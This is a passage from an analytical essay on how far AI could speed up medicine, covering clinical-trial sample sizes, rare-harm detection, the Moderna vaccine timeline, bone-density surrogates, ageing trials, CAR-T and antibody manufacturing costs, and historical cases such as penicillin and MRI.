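Teslo quotes Amodei as guessing that trials will take one year, but in the transcript of the February 2026 interview, it is the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, who supposes a year. Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". In his 2024 essay, however, Amodei allows about a year for a drug that works extremely well, so Teslo is arguing against something close to his real view.

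Teslo doubts, for two reasons, that AI could reduce trials to a formality by making success nearly certain. AI would need far more data from people to reach that point, and those data come from trials. Even a drug that everyone expects to work also has to improve an endpoint, which for some diseases takes years to observe.

Teslo is right that confidence alone doesn't shorten a trial, but designing drugs with larger effects can both raise the success rate and shrink trials. If AI only gets better at picking weak drugs that will narrowly pass, the success rate will rise but trials will stay as large as before. There is little sign so far that AI is designing stronger drugs, since AI-designed drugs succeed in Phase II about as often as others.

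### How many patients it takes to see a benefit

Patients vary, so two groups would have different average results even if everyone took a placebo. A trial has to be large enough for the drug's effect to stand out from such chance differences.

Let s be the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much patients vary, and let d be the true difference the drug makes to the average. With n patients in each group, the typical chance difference between the two averages, called the standard error, is s·√(2/n). By convention, researchers call a result positive if the observed difference is at least about 2 standard errors, which would happen only 5 percent of the time if the drug did nothing. For an 80 percent chance of passing that test, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8·s·√(2/n) and solving for n gives

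Patients per group ≈ 16·s²/d²

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommended that statisticians memorise this formula for rough estimates. The ratio d/s is the effect size, so the number of patients needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect size. The table also shows how long a trial would take if researchers recruited 20 patients a month and followed each one for a year.

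| Effect size | Share of treated patients who do better than the average untreated patient | Patients per group | Months to recruit both groups | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 1,600 | 160 | 172 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 400 | 40 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 64 | 6 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16 | 2 | 14 |

Raising the effect size from 0.2 to 1.0 cuts the number of patients needed by a factor of 25 but the length of the trial by a factor of less than four. No effect size could bring this trial below 12 months unless researchers shortened the follow-up. Stronger drugs therefore save the most time when recruitment takes up most of the trial, and very little when follow-up does.

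The standard of proof affects the size of a trial less than the strength of the drug does. Lehr replaces 16 with 36 when researchers accept only a 1 percent risk of a false positive and want a 95 percent chance of detecting a real effect, so they need 2.25 times as many patients. If the effect size is half as large, they need four times as many.

Some delays do come from rules. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review a Phase I trial before it starts. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval, and the sponsor then notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time. This evidence is thin, but the difference could not come from biology.

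Researchers also have to guess the effect size before a trial starts. *Sample size calculations* applies Lehr's formula to blood-pressure studies from one systematic review. If researchers expect a fall of 6.9 millimetres of mercury, they need 75 patients per group. For the average fall of 2.5 they need 722, and for a fall of 1 they need 4,624. A trial with 75 patients per group would probably miss the average effect, so its patients would have contributed very little. AI that predicted effect sizes more accurately could prevent some of this waste without making any drug stronger.

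### Waiting for deaths, fractures and infections

Many of the outcomes that matter most to patients are events, such as a death or a broken hip. How much a trial can show about these outcomes depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. If nobody in a trial dies, the trial can't show whether the drug prevents death.

Researchers express the effect on events as a hazard ratio. At a hazard ratio of 0.8, treated patients have events at 80 percent of the rate of untreated patients. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* uses a formula by the statistician David Schoenfeld for the number of events a trial needs. With two equal groups and the same standard of proof as before, it reduces to

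Events needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln HR)²

where HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The last two columns of the table convert events into patient-years. One patient-year is one patient followed for one year, so 7,000 patient-years could mean 7,000 patients for one year or 1,000 patients for seven.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Patient-years if 10% of untreated patients have an event each year | Patient-years if 1% do |
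|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,830 | 29,800 | 298,000 |
| 0.8 | 630 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
| 0.7 | 247 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 870 | 8,700 |

A trial of a drug that halves the death rate needs to observe only about a tenth as many deaths as a trial of one that cuts it by a fifth. It needs about an eighth as many patient-years, rather than a tenth, because deaths accumulate more slowly when the drug prevents more of them. How common the event is matters just as much. Proving that a drug halves the rate of a rare event takes more patient-years (8,700) than proving that it cuts the rate of a common one by a fifth (7,000).

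*Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* describes a heart-failure trial with a hazard ratio of about 0.85 for death or a hospital stay. The trial needs 1,156 such events. About 54 percent of patients would have one during a median follow-up of two and a half years, so researchers would have to recruit about 2,140 people.

### Harms that a stronger drug doesn't reveal sooner

The benefit of a stronger drug is easier to detect, but its rare harms are still just as hard to detect. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in a fraction p of patients. The chance that none of n patients has the reaction is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. If researchers see no cases in n patients, they can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" to reviewers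 who are tempted to conclude that a drug without reported harms is safe. To rule out a reaction more common than 1 in 1,000, researchers need 3,000 treated patients with no cases.

This is the easy case, because it assumes that the reaction almost never happens without the drug. Heart attacks do happen without it, so researchers have to compare treated and untreated patients. Suppose 1 percent of untreated patients have a heart attack during the trial. Lehr's formula for proportions gives a trial size of about 2,400 patients per group to detect a doubling of this risk, and about 166,000 per group to detect one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients.

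Regulators ask for much less than this before approval. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators share, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people are expected to have taken the drug, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. Developers do not have to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If 100 people take a drug for a year without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 percent.

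The requirement for a year of treatment is partly a regulatory choice and partly a result of biology. ICH describes the choice of 100 patients as largely a matter of judgement, and notes that most side effects first appear within a few months. But some become more common with time, and researchers can't find out what a drug does in the second year of treatment by giving it to more people for one year. The hormone DES, which doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the 1940s, caused a rare cancer in some of their daughters, usually in their teens or twenties.

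American and Japanese regulators require the 12-month data before approval. So under present rules, a drug for long-term use against a non-life-threatening condition can't go from its first patient to approval within a year, no matter how well it works.

People will accept more uncertainty about a drug's harms when its benefit is large. ICH says larger safety studies may be necessary when the benefit is small or when only a fraction of the people who take the drug will benefit. A patient with a fatal cancer may reasonably take a drug that could turn out to kill 1 in 200, but a healthy 50-year-old has much less reason to. Amodei's prediction is therefore most plausible for very effective drugs against deadly diseases, and least plausible for drugs that prevent disease in healthy people.

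Researchers can also look for rare harms after approval, when many more people take the drug. AI could search health records for these harms quickly. However, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) explains that doctors don't choose treatments at random. They are more likely to give COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, to patients who are already at risk of bleeding in the gut, so the drugs can appear to cause bleeding even if they don't. Such distortions can easily account for a small apparent risk, and better analysis can correct them only if the records show how the patients differed.

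### The Moderna vaccine: two days to design, eleven months to authorise

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how fast a trial can go when the product works extremely well. Scientists in China released the virus's genome in January 2020. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health were able to settle on a design within days because researchers had already spent years studying related viruses. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, eleven months after the genome's release, so an instant design would have saved only a few days.

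Moderna saved time mainly by overlapping steps that developers usually take one after another. It injected the first volunteer on 16 March, while animal tests were still under way. It began Phase II in May, before Phase I had finished, and Phase III on 27 July, while researchers were still following the Phase II volunteers. It also made doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked. These overlaps removed the gaps between stages but did not shorten each volunteer's follow-up.

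About 30,000 people joined Phase III, and half of them received a placebo. They had two injections 28 days apart, and researchers counted cases of COVID-19 from 14 days after the second. The plan called for 151 cases, enough to detect a vaccine that prevented 60 percent of infections with symptoms. By mid-November there were 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. The final analysis included 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group, which means the vaccine prevented about 94 percent of the cases expected without it.

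Cases accumulated quickly because the virus was spreading fast in the United States and people fell ill within days of catching it. Volunteers on placebo developed COVID-19 at a rate of almost 6 percent a year. At a tenth of that rate, the same 30,000 people would have needed about ten times as long to produce as many cases, even with the same vaccine. Developers of Zika vaccines had this problem when the epidemic faded after 2016.

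Amodei says the mRNA vaccines took nine months to approve and argues that about two might have been enough. Two months could have been long enough to show that the vaccines worked. The two doses and the wait for immunity take six weeks, which leaves about 18 days to count cases. At the rate in Moderna's trial, 15,000 people on placebo would have had about 40 cases in those 18 days, enough to show the benefit of a vaccine this effective. But all 30,000 volunteers would have had to start on the first day, whereas enrolment took about three months, and there would have been no earlier trial to help choose the dose.

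Safety was the other obstacle. The FDA wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. With the 28 days between doses, that already comes to three months. Even then, by the rule of three, a trial with 15,000 vaccinated people could rule out only harms more common than 1 in 5,000. Millions of people had received mRNA vaccines before doctors recognised that they occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men. Three or four months therefore seems a more realistic minimum for a vaccine of this kind, unless regulators accept less safety data from healthy people.

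### Osteoporosis: a reliable animal model and a slow endpoint

Osteoporosis makes bones fragile, mainly in women after menopause. Teslo uses it as the main example because it has an animal model that predicts results in patients well, which most chronic diseases lack. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help the rats usually help women. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7 percent of the time, compared with an average of 57.8 percent across diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Teslo reports that only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

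These numbers follow from the formula for events. Suppose 1 percent of untreated patients each year have the kind of fracture the trial counts, and the drug prevents 30 percent of those fractures. The trial then needs 247 fractures, which takes 29,000 patient-years of follow-up, or nearly 10,000 people followed for three years. A perfect animal model would prevent the trials that fail, but it would not shorten the ones that succeed.

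A stronger drug would make the trial much smaller. If it prevented half the fractures, 2,900 people followed for three years would be enough. If it prevented all of them, a trial of 1,200 people would have about six fractures in a year, all in the untreated group, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. The 1,500 people ICH expects for safety would then determine the trial's size. The osteoporosis example therefore supports Teslo's point about success rates but doesn't refute Amodei's point about effect sizes. However, existing osteoporosis drugs already prevent many fractures, so a trial that compares a new drug with standard treatment has fewer fractures to count and less room for a dramatic improvement.

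Researchers can avoid the wait for fractures by using bone density as a surrogate endpoint. Few patients break a bone in any year, but researchers can measure density in every patient, so the formula for averages applies. If a drug raised density by half a standard deviation compared with placebo, 64 patients per group would be enough to detect it.

A treatment can improve a surrogate marker without helping the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular beats were a sign of danger. Researchers later ran a large trial with death as the endpoint and found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. A surrogate is trustworthy only if trials have shown that treatments that improve it also improve the outcome.

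Bone density now has that evidence. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted hip bone density as a validated surrogate for trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, propose comparing the change over 24 months. A trial that would have followed patients for three to five years could therefore follow them for two and recruit far fewer people. A surrogate also needs a threshold, which *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density Are Applicable to Trials* (2025) estimates for bone density, so developers will have to show more than a slight increase. They will still need safety data from many more than 128 patients.

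Researchers validated the surrogate endpoint using data on 160,000 patients in 52 randomised trials, collected from about 15 companies, according to ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint*. The project took 12 years. IFP's *Proxy Praxis* reports that no other surrogate endpoint has completed the FDA's formal qualification programme. The agency mostly agrees on surrogates with developers case by case.

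Companies had already run the trials, so most of those 12 years were not spent waiting on biology. Teslo blames scattered data, a slow and opaque review process, and a lack of funding for something that any competitor can use once it exists. AI could probably have done the analysis in days and might have helped to clean and combine the data, but it would still have needed 160,000 patients to take part in trials and the companies to share their results.

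Faster endpoints also attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumours. The two groups differ in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap. But the study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent. If AI makes good candidates plentiful, companies may therefore concentrate on diseases with quick endpoints and neglect those with slow ones.

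### Ageing and the wait for a lifespan

A drug against ageing would have slow endpoints, healthy users and no validated surrogate. Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, because showing an effect on lifespan would require following large numbers of people for decades. Studies in other primates would not be much quicker. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to measure primate lifespan at scale. Two American studies of calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys began in the late 1980s, took more than 20 years to report on survival, and reached different conclusions. Rats live only two or three years. Amodei notes that some drugs already extend their maximum lifespan by 25 to 50 percent, but nobody knows whether those drugs would do the same for people.

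A trial in people doesn't have to last a lifetime, because researchers can compare death rates. About 2 percent of 70-year-olds die each year, and the rate doubles with roughly every eight years of age. Suppose a drug stopped ageing completely at 70. A year later, the treated group would still have the death rate of 70-year-olds, while the untreated group would have that of 71-year-olds. The drug would look weak at that point, with a hazard ratio of 0.92, and the ratio would take eight years to reach 0.5.

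The table gives rough numbers for trials that start at age 70, using the formula for events and the average effect over each trial.

| Length of trial | People needed if the drug stops ageing | People needed if it slows ageing by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100,000 | 2.4 million |
| 5 years | 6,000 | 130,000 |
| 10 years | 700 | 14,000 |

In trials of ageing drugs, recruiting more people is a very poor substitute for waiting, because the effect takes time to build up. Teslo's "decades" is too pessimistic for a drug that stops ageing, because a trial about as large as those for osteoporosis could detect its effect in five years. For a drug that slows ageing modestly, ten years would be quick. Either trial would take up much of the five to ten years in which Amodei expects a century of progress, and leave little time to learn from a failure and try again.

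A drug that reversed ageing would be easier to test. If it immediately gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 62-year-olds, the hazard ratio would be 0.5 from the start, and 4,400 people followed for one year would be enough. Patients would presumably also become measurably stronger and healthier. A commenter on Asimov Press argues against Teslo that if every patient were healthy by every measure within months, nobody would need a 15-year study. The argument is persuasive about the drug's benefit, but six months of excellent health can't rule out a cancer that takes ten years to develop, and people might take an ageing drug for the rest of their lives.

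For drugs that only slow ageing, Amodei thinks the most important need may be reliable biological markers of ageing that a treatment can't improve without slowing ageing itself. Grey hair is a sign of age, but it would fail as a marker because dyeing it doesn't slow ageing. If a good marker responded within a year with an effect size of 0.5, a trial would need 128 people for one year to test for benefit, instead of 6,000 people for five years. Researchers could then test several drugs in succession within a decade, each improving on the last.

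As Transformer points out, the problem is circular, because AI could help validate markers that make trials faster, but the data for this have to come from human trials at their present speed. AI can already search existing health records for markers that track age or predict death. Validating one, however, requires trials in which a treatment changed both the marker and survival. Researchers had 52 trials to draw on for osteoporosis, and there is no comparable collection for ageing.

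Researchers could start by testing stored blood from old trials of drugs that reduce deaths, such as statins, to see whether a proposed marker of ageing would have predicted the benefit. This evidence would be only partial, because statins mainly prevent heart attacks and strokes, so a marker could predict their benefit by reflecting the health of the arteries without reflecting ageing in the rest of the body.

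Researchers could also overlap the steps, as Moderna did. They could start a long trial of the first promising drug and meanwhile use an unproven marker to develop better ones. If the long trial confirmed the marker, trials of later drugs could measure it instead of waiting for deaths. If it didn't, researchers would have spent five or ten years improving drugs' effects on the wrong marker.

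## Manufacturing and the industries medicine depends on

Moderna made doses of its vaccine before it knew whether the vaccine worked, so that it could start selling them once the FDA authorized it. Manufacturing is an input to medical progress, just as patients are. Researchers need a supply of the treatment for every trial, and an approved treatment improves health only as fast as factories can make it. How much manufacturing limits progress depends mostly on the type of treatment.

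### A pill, an antibody and a cell therapy

Most pills contain a small molecule, which chemists can build from simpler chemicals in a fixed series of reactions. A factory mixes this active ingredient with filler and presses the mixture into tablets. *Estimated generic prices of cancer medicines deemed cost-ineffective in England* uses export prices from 2014 and early 2015 to estimate the cost of making the leukaemia drug dasatinib. The active ingredient for one tablet cost 18 pence, the filler less than a penny and the pressing about 3 pence, so a month's supply cost about £6 to make.

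Better chemistry can let the same factory treat more people. According to *Designing the next generation of medicines for malaria control and eradication*, most ingredients of the standard malaria drugs cost $100 to $1,000 per kilogram when made by the tonne, and an adult may need as much as 3 grams. If chemists found a drug that worked at 30 milligrams, a kilogram would treat 100 times as many people as it would at 3 grams each.

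A monoclonal antibody is a protein that binds to one chosen target, such as part of a virus. It is too large and complex for chemists to assemble economically, so living cells have to make it. *Developing affordable monoclonal antibodies for LMICs through high performance manufacturing processes* describes how to make one against cholera. Cells grow in a tank for 21 days and produce roughly 8 grams of antibody per litre. Technicians then filter the liquid, capture the antibody on a resin column, hold it in acid to inactivate viruses, run it through two more columns, filter it again and concentrate it. *Manufacturability is access* (Love, Martin and Orella, 2026) puts the cost of making antibodies at $50 to $100 per gram, which is 50 to 1,000 times the cost of the malaria ingredients by weight.

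CAR-T therapy, a treatment for blood cancers, is usually made from the patient's own immune cells. Technicians isolate the T cells, insert a gene that makes them attack the cancer, grow them for 3 to 12 days, test them and send them back. Because every patient needs a separate batch, a CAR-T maker can't serve more patients by using a bigger tank, as an antibody maker can (Sadhu, Schmittlein et al., 2026, *Performance of a modular robotic cluster matches skilled human operators*). *The potential of microfluidic cell analysis in CAR T cell therapy manufacturing* puts the manufacturing cost at $170,000 to $220,000 per batch, for a treatment priced at about $500,000.

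| | Pill | Antibody | CAR-T from the patient's own cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what makes it | Chemical reactions | Cells in a tank | Technicians, from each patient's cells |
| Time | Factories make it in advance | About 3 weeks of growth, then purification, in advance | About 2 to 8 weeks, while the patient waits |
| Manufacturing cost | Pennies per tablet | $50 to $100 per gram | About $200,000 per patient |
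| How to double output | Make a bigger batch | Add or enlarge tanks | Run twice as many batches |

The wait for a cell therapy can be fatal. *Barriers and Blueprints* reports that 13 to 54 days pass between collecting the cells and infusing them, and that up to 31 percent of patients drop out during that time, most often because their cancer progresses. AJMC (2026) reports that the time from referral to infusion is sometimes two months or longer. Bequette (2026), in *Process Systems Engineering in Precision Medicine*, cites a study of one myeloma therapy in which the median time on the waiting list was six months and only a quarter of patients ever received CAR-T. That study is several years old, and companies have expanded since. MM+M reported that Gilead, one of the largest producers, planned to raise its capacity from about 10,000 treatments a year to more than 24,000 by 2026.

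Manufacturing also slows research on these therapies, because every trial participant needs a separate batch. Bequette describes a solid-tumour trial in which switching from manual to automated production delayed enrolment by more than six months.

### How much automation saves

Weltin, De Graaf and colleagues (2026), in *Industrializing CAR-T cell therapy*, compared the cost per patient of making CAR-T cells by hand and by machine. They left out the expensive viruses that most manufacturers use to insert the gene, so their totals are well below $200,000. When cells were made for one patient at a time, full automation cut the cost only from €63,000 to €57,000. For 12 patients in parallel, the cost was €42,000 with automation and €61,000 by hand.

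The savings from automation are limited because materials, such as reagents and disposable plastic parts, make up 55 to 70 percent of the cost, and each patient needs a full set. Even if AI and robots removed every other cost, the same budget would pay for only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many treatments. However, the companies that supply the materials also pay workers and run factories, so automating the whole supply chain could lower the cost of materials too.

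Weltin and colleagues emphasise cleanroom space, where automation helps much more. An automated line can make 12 treatments at once in 34 square metres, while a partly automated one needs 182. But space can't be the main constraint now. They estimate that Germany has about 80,000 square metres of cleanroom. At their figure for manual production, that would be enough to treat 40,000 people a year, more than the makers of the leading products had treated worldwide by May 2025. Either other products occupy nearly all of this space or something else is scarcer, such as trained staff, money or hospital capacity.

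Robots can already do some of the skilled work. Sadhu and colleagues, several of whom work for a robotics company, found that their system matched experienced operators at counting, isolating and washing cells. They tested these steps separately, and people still assembled the disposable parts by hand. A complete robotic line would raise throughput, but the cells would take just as long to grow.

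Changing the treatment could help more than automating the factory. *Research advances and application prospects of CAR-T therapy* describes two ways to do this. Manufacturers could edit donor cells to reduce the risk of rejection and make them in large batches, which might halve the cost. Or doctors could inject genetic instructions that turn T cells into CAR-T cells inside the body, so no factory would have to handle the patient's cells. *Challenges and opportunities*, a review of CAR-T in autoimmune disease, warns that donor cells must still avoid rejection and survive long enough to work, and that manufacturers need better ways to check the edits. These are research problems, so extra cognition should help, though only experiments and trials can confirm the answers.

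### The bottlenecks Trefethen expects to remain

Jacob Trefethen, who works at a foundation that funds medical research, expects AI to relieve some bottlenecks more than others. In a 2025 episode of the podcast *Hard Drugs*, he and the science writer Saloni Dattani followed a drug from discovery to delivery and discussed what AI could do at each stage. Both were hopeful about finding new uses for old drugs and about designing proteins, where researchers have plenty of well-organised data. Trefethen was most doubtful that AI could help with long-term safety data, complex manufacturing and delivery.

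On safety, he struggles to see how AI could avoid the need for several years of human data on a drug that healthy people take every day. He adds that someone he respects thinks he is far too conservative about this.

Trefethen considers making small molecules a solved problem, but he sees antibodies as a warning. Manufacturers have had about 50 years to make antibodies cheaper, yet he says they still cost too much to protect West African children from malaria each rainy season. He thinks the price would have to fall below $10 per gram, which he expects to require large investments in new plants and many small improvements that manufacturers discover only by running the plants. LifeArc, a medical research charity, confirms that costs fell considerably over 30 years and then levelled off at $50 to $100 per gram.

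The malaria example may be less clear-cut than Trefethen suggests. *Advances in population-based interventions to control falciparum malaria* estimates that an antibody at $50 per gram would cost $3 per child per cycle, similar to the preventive drugs children take now. But $3 buys only 60 milligrams at that price. The 150-milligram dose that prevented 67 percent of cases over six months would cost $7.50, or $1.50 at Trefethen's target of $10 per gram.

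Love and colleagues explain why a cost of $10 is hard to reach. Running the process continuously instead of in batches lowers the cost to just over $30, and replacing mammalian cells with simpler organisms such as yeast could lower it to about $20. They think only small, fully automated factories in countries with low costs can routinely get below $10. They work for a company that develops this kind of manufacturing, and the below-$10 figure comes from their own model of technologies not yet in use. In October 2025 the Gates Foundation and LifeArc awarded nine grants to projects aiming for $10.

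Dattani was more optimistic about manufacturing. Laboratories once grew cells in animal serum, until researchers found that a few ingredients were enough. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from millions of dollars to under a thousand after a concerted effort. Trefethen would welcome a similar effort for antibodies but doubts that a lack of intelligence is preventing one. Redesigning the yeast seems to be largely a research problem, where AI could help a great deal, while building and improving the production plant seems much less so.

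Delivery can be a bottleneck even when a drug is cheap. The malaria drug artemisinin costs pennies to make, yet about 600,000 people a year still die of malaria. Some patients live too far from a clinic, and others receive fake or substandard drugs. Treatments that require repeated monitoring are expensive even if nobody makes a profit, because they need staff and machines. Countries also differ enormously in what they can afford. Health spending is about $12,000 per person per year in the United States and $90 in Nigeria.

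These obstacles limit health more than they limit research. AI could double the number of new medicines each year without helping someone who has no clinic nearby. Trefethen hopes that well-chosen combinations of cheap pills could avoid some of the problem, but he thinks complicated treatments will require economic growth.

### Is the world economy too small?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, centre their argument on economic growth. They think extending human lives past 120 would require technologies such as molecular machines that repair cells, or the regeneration of whole tissues. These would depend on industries that do not yet exist, such as ones that supply advanced materials or build with nanoscale precision. Better medical research could not make up for their absence. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments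 for AI that automates software engineering, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that general-purpose AI matters more than medical AI.

They say penicillin, one of their two examples, remained a laboratory curiosity until wartime investment made large-scale production possible. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928 but could not purify it. A team at Oxford led by Howard Florey began studying it about a decade later and showed in May 1940 that it saved infected mice. In February 1941 the team treated a policeman with a severe infection. He began to recover, but the team ran out of penicillin, even after extracting some from his urine, and he died.

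Production was clearly the bottleneck by then. But a lack of factories doesn't explain most of the twelve-year delay before 1940, when nobody had shown that injecting penicillin could cure an infected animal and companies had little reason to make it.

Expanding penicillin production to an industrial scale took about three years. Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States in mid-1941. A government laboratory in Illinois found that the mould grew much better in corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, and later found a more productive strain on a mouldy melon. Pfizer, which already used moulds to make citric acid for food and drinks, converted an old ice factory in about half a year and opened it in March 1944. American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 1,700 billion in 1944 and 6,800 billion in 1945.

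Barnett and colleagues credit expertise from the explosives, aviation fuel and rubber industries with helping to produce penicillin. Engineers from the fuel and rubber industries helped design the factories, but the knowledge of how to grow moulds came largely from the food ingredients industry. This fits their broader point that medicine relies on industries built for other purposes. However, a better strain and nutrient also multiplied the output of every tank, so research reduced the number of factories needed.

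Another example is the MRI scanner, which nobody could have built in 1925 at any price. A modern scanner needs liquid helium to cool its superconducting magnet, sensitive radio electronics, and a computer to turn the signals into images. Physicists had liquefied helium in 1908 and discovered superconductivity in 1911, but laboratories could not buy a reliable helium liquefier until the late 1940s. Superconducting wire that worked in strong magnetic fields became available in the early 1960s, and affordable computers came later. Paul Lauterbur published the first magnetic resonance image in 1973, and hospitals began buying scanners in the early 1980s.

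The example shows that medical research alone could not have produced MRI, but it does not show that the economy of 1925 was just too small. Scanners detect how atomic nuclei respond to radio waves. Physicists first observed this response in 1938, and did not observe it in ordinary liquids and solids until 1946. Without that discovery, an economy ten times larger would not have had MRI in 1925. The first useful scanners also did not need all of these industries. In 1980 a team in Aberdeen scanned patients with an ordinary electromagnet, which required no liquid helium. Most of the essential components existed several years before Lauterbur's image, so part of the delay was because no one had yet had the idea.

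### A short-run ceiling that the long run could raise

Barnett and colleagues call medical AI necessary but insufficient, and their argument supports a short-run limit on what it can do alone. If factories and supply chains stay as they are, better research can produce only the treatments that existing industries can make. This hardly constrains pills, but it seriously constrains cell therapies and might prevent molecular repair machines from being made at all. Nobody knows whether such machines are possible, and Trefethen finds the idea too vague to assess.

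Barnett and colleagues expect AI to raise the ceiling in the long run, because AI workers could design, build and manage factories throughout the economy and so make scarce inputs more plentiful. In the production function, E, the quantity of everything other than cognition, would increase along with cognition. This would help least with inputs that factories can't make, such as patients with a rare disease or the years a side effect takes to appear. Barnett and colleagues also accept that today's AI is too unreliable for this, and that running more of it would bring only incremental improvements.

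They don't estimate how large the economy would have to become, or how long that would take. The time depends heavily on how fast industry grows. Capacity grows about a thousandfold in a decade if it doubles every year, but only fourfold if it doubles every five years.

Weltin and colleagues estimate that more than 64 million people a year might become eligible for CAR-T therapy worldwide if it also works for autoimmune diseases and solid tumours. If factories could make enough CAR-T for 50,000 people a year now and doubled their capacity every two years, slightly slower than Gilead planned, they would need about 20 years to reach 64 million. At the rate American penicillin production grew from 1943 to 1945, they would need less than three years.

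Penicillin had several advantages that a new therapy may lack. Production started from almost nothing, the government gave it wartime priority, and companies could adapt equipment they already understood. One tank served thousands of patients. A modern manufacturer has to show regulators that its process is consistent, and much of the necessary knowledge is hard to write down. Trefethen said that transferring a manufacturing process from one company to another can take 18 months and cost $10 million, whereas processes for small molecules transfer easily. Dattani suggested recording technicians with head-mounted cameras, and Trefethen thought that better AI might eventually learn from the recordings.

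Supply chains can add further delays. If five suppliers each need 18 months to expand, and each waits for the next to finish and place orders before starting, expanding the whole chain takes seven and a half years. If they all start at once, it takes 18 months, but they risk building factories that nobody needs. AI could help them plan and predict demand, but someone would still have to accept the risk, as governments did for penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines.

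Barnett and colleagues imagine trillions of AI processors, and their plan would also require robots for physical work. Today's factories and workers would have to build the first of these machines. The expansion could accelerate once AI and robots build more factories themselves, but in the early years it would depend on the same scarce equipment and skilled people as everything else.

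## Redesigning research so that it needs less of what is scarce

When American researchers found a better strain of mould, every fermentation tank produced more penicillin, so the country needed fewer tanks. Optimists expect AI to similarly reduce the number of experiments and patients that research needs. The production function's ceilings assume that research methods stay the same, so that an experiment always contributes the same amount. That assumption would fail if AI invented better methods.

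### What a new method changes in the equation

Suppose a new method makes each experiment worth m of the old ones. The quantity E in the production function then becomes m·E:

Y = [a·C^θ + (1 − a)·(m·E)^θ]^(1/θ)

If σ is below 1 and cognition becomes unlimited, the cognition term vanishes as before, and the ceiling on output is m times as high. For example, a programme that spends half its money on cognition, with σ at 0.5 and a fixed quantity of experiments, has a ceiling of 2. If each experiment becomes worth five of the old ones, the ceiling rises to 10.

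A new method can also change s or σ. If chemists learn to calculate something they used to measure, spending moves from experiments to cognition and s rises. An increase in s from 50 to 75 percent raises the programme's ceiling from 2 to 4. If cognition becomes easier to substitute for experiments in general, so that σ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while s stays at 50 percent, the ceiling rises from 2 to 5. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling. A rise in s and a rise in σ often describe the same invention, so multiplying the two gains would count it twice.

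The optimists' reply is therefore sound as mathematics. How much it matters depends on how large m can become, and how soon.

### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei gives the best-known argument that intelligence can produce new methods quickly. It has five premises.

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology.
2. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments.
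3. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Some waited because other scientists did not support them, as happened with mRNA vaccines.
4. Successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts.
5. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

He concludes that the rate of these discoveries would rise at least tenfold with many more talented researchers, which AI could supply. He bases his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years on this conclusion.

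The premises do not quite establish the conclusion. If major discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. Amodei expects the rest of biology and medicine mostly to follow from the major discoveries. If so, the total speed-up could approach tenfold. But laboratories need time to learn new tools. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight researchers, who ranked the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools and findings as the most serious limit on faster research.

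There is good evidence that some people are unusually skilled at inventing tools. David Liu's laboratory developed PACE, a rapid method of evolving proteins, in 2011. According to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), Liu then developed base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, in 2016. His laboratory followed with prime editing, which rewrites longer stretches, in 2019. However, a scientist with one great success also attracts money, students and equipment, so the later successes may be partly due to running more experiments.

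The premise about funding is weaker, because we hear about the small projects that succeeded and rarely about those that failed. Suppose there are 900 small projects, each with a 1 percent chance of a major discovery, and 100 well-funded ones, each with a 3 percent chance. On average, the small projects would make 9 of the 12 discoveries, even though generous funding triples a project's chances.

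### What biologists were missing before CRISPR

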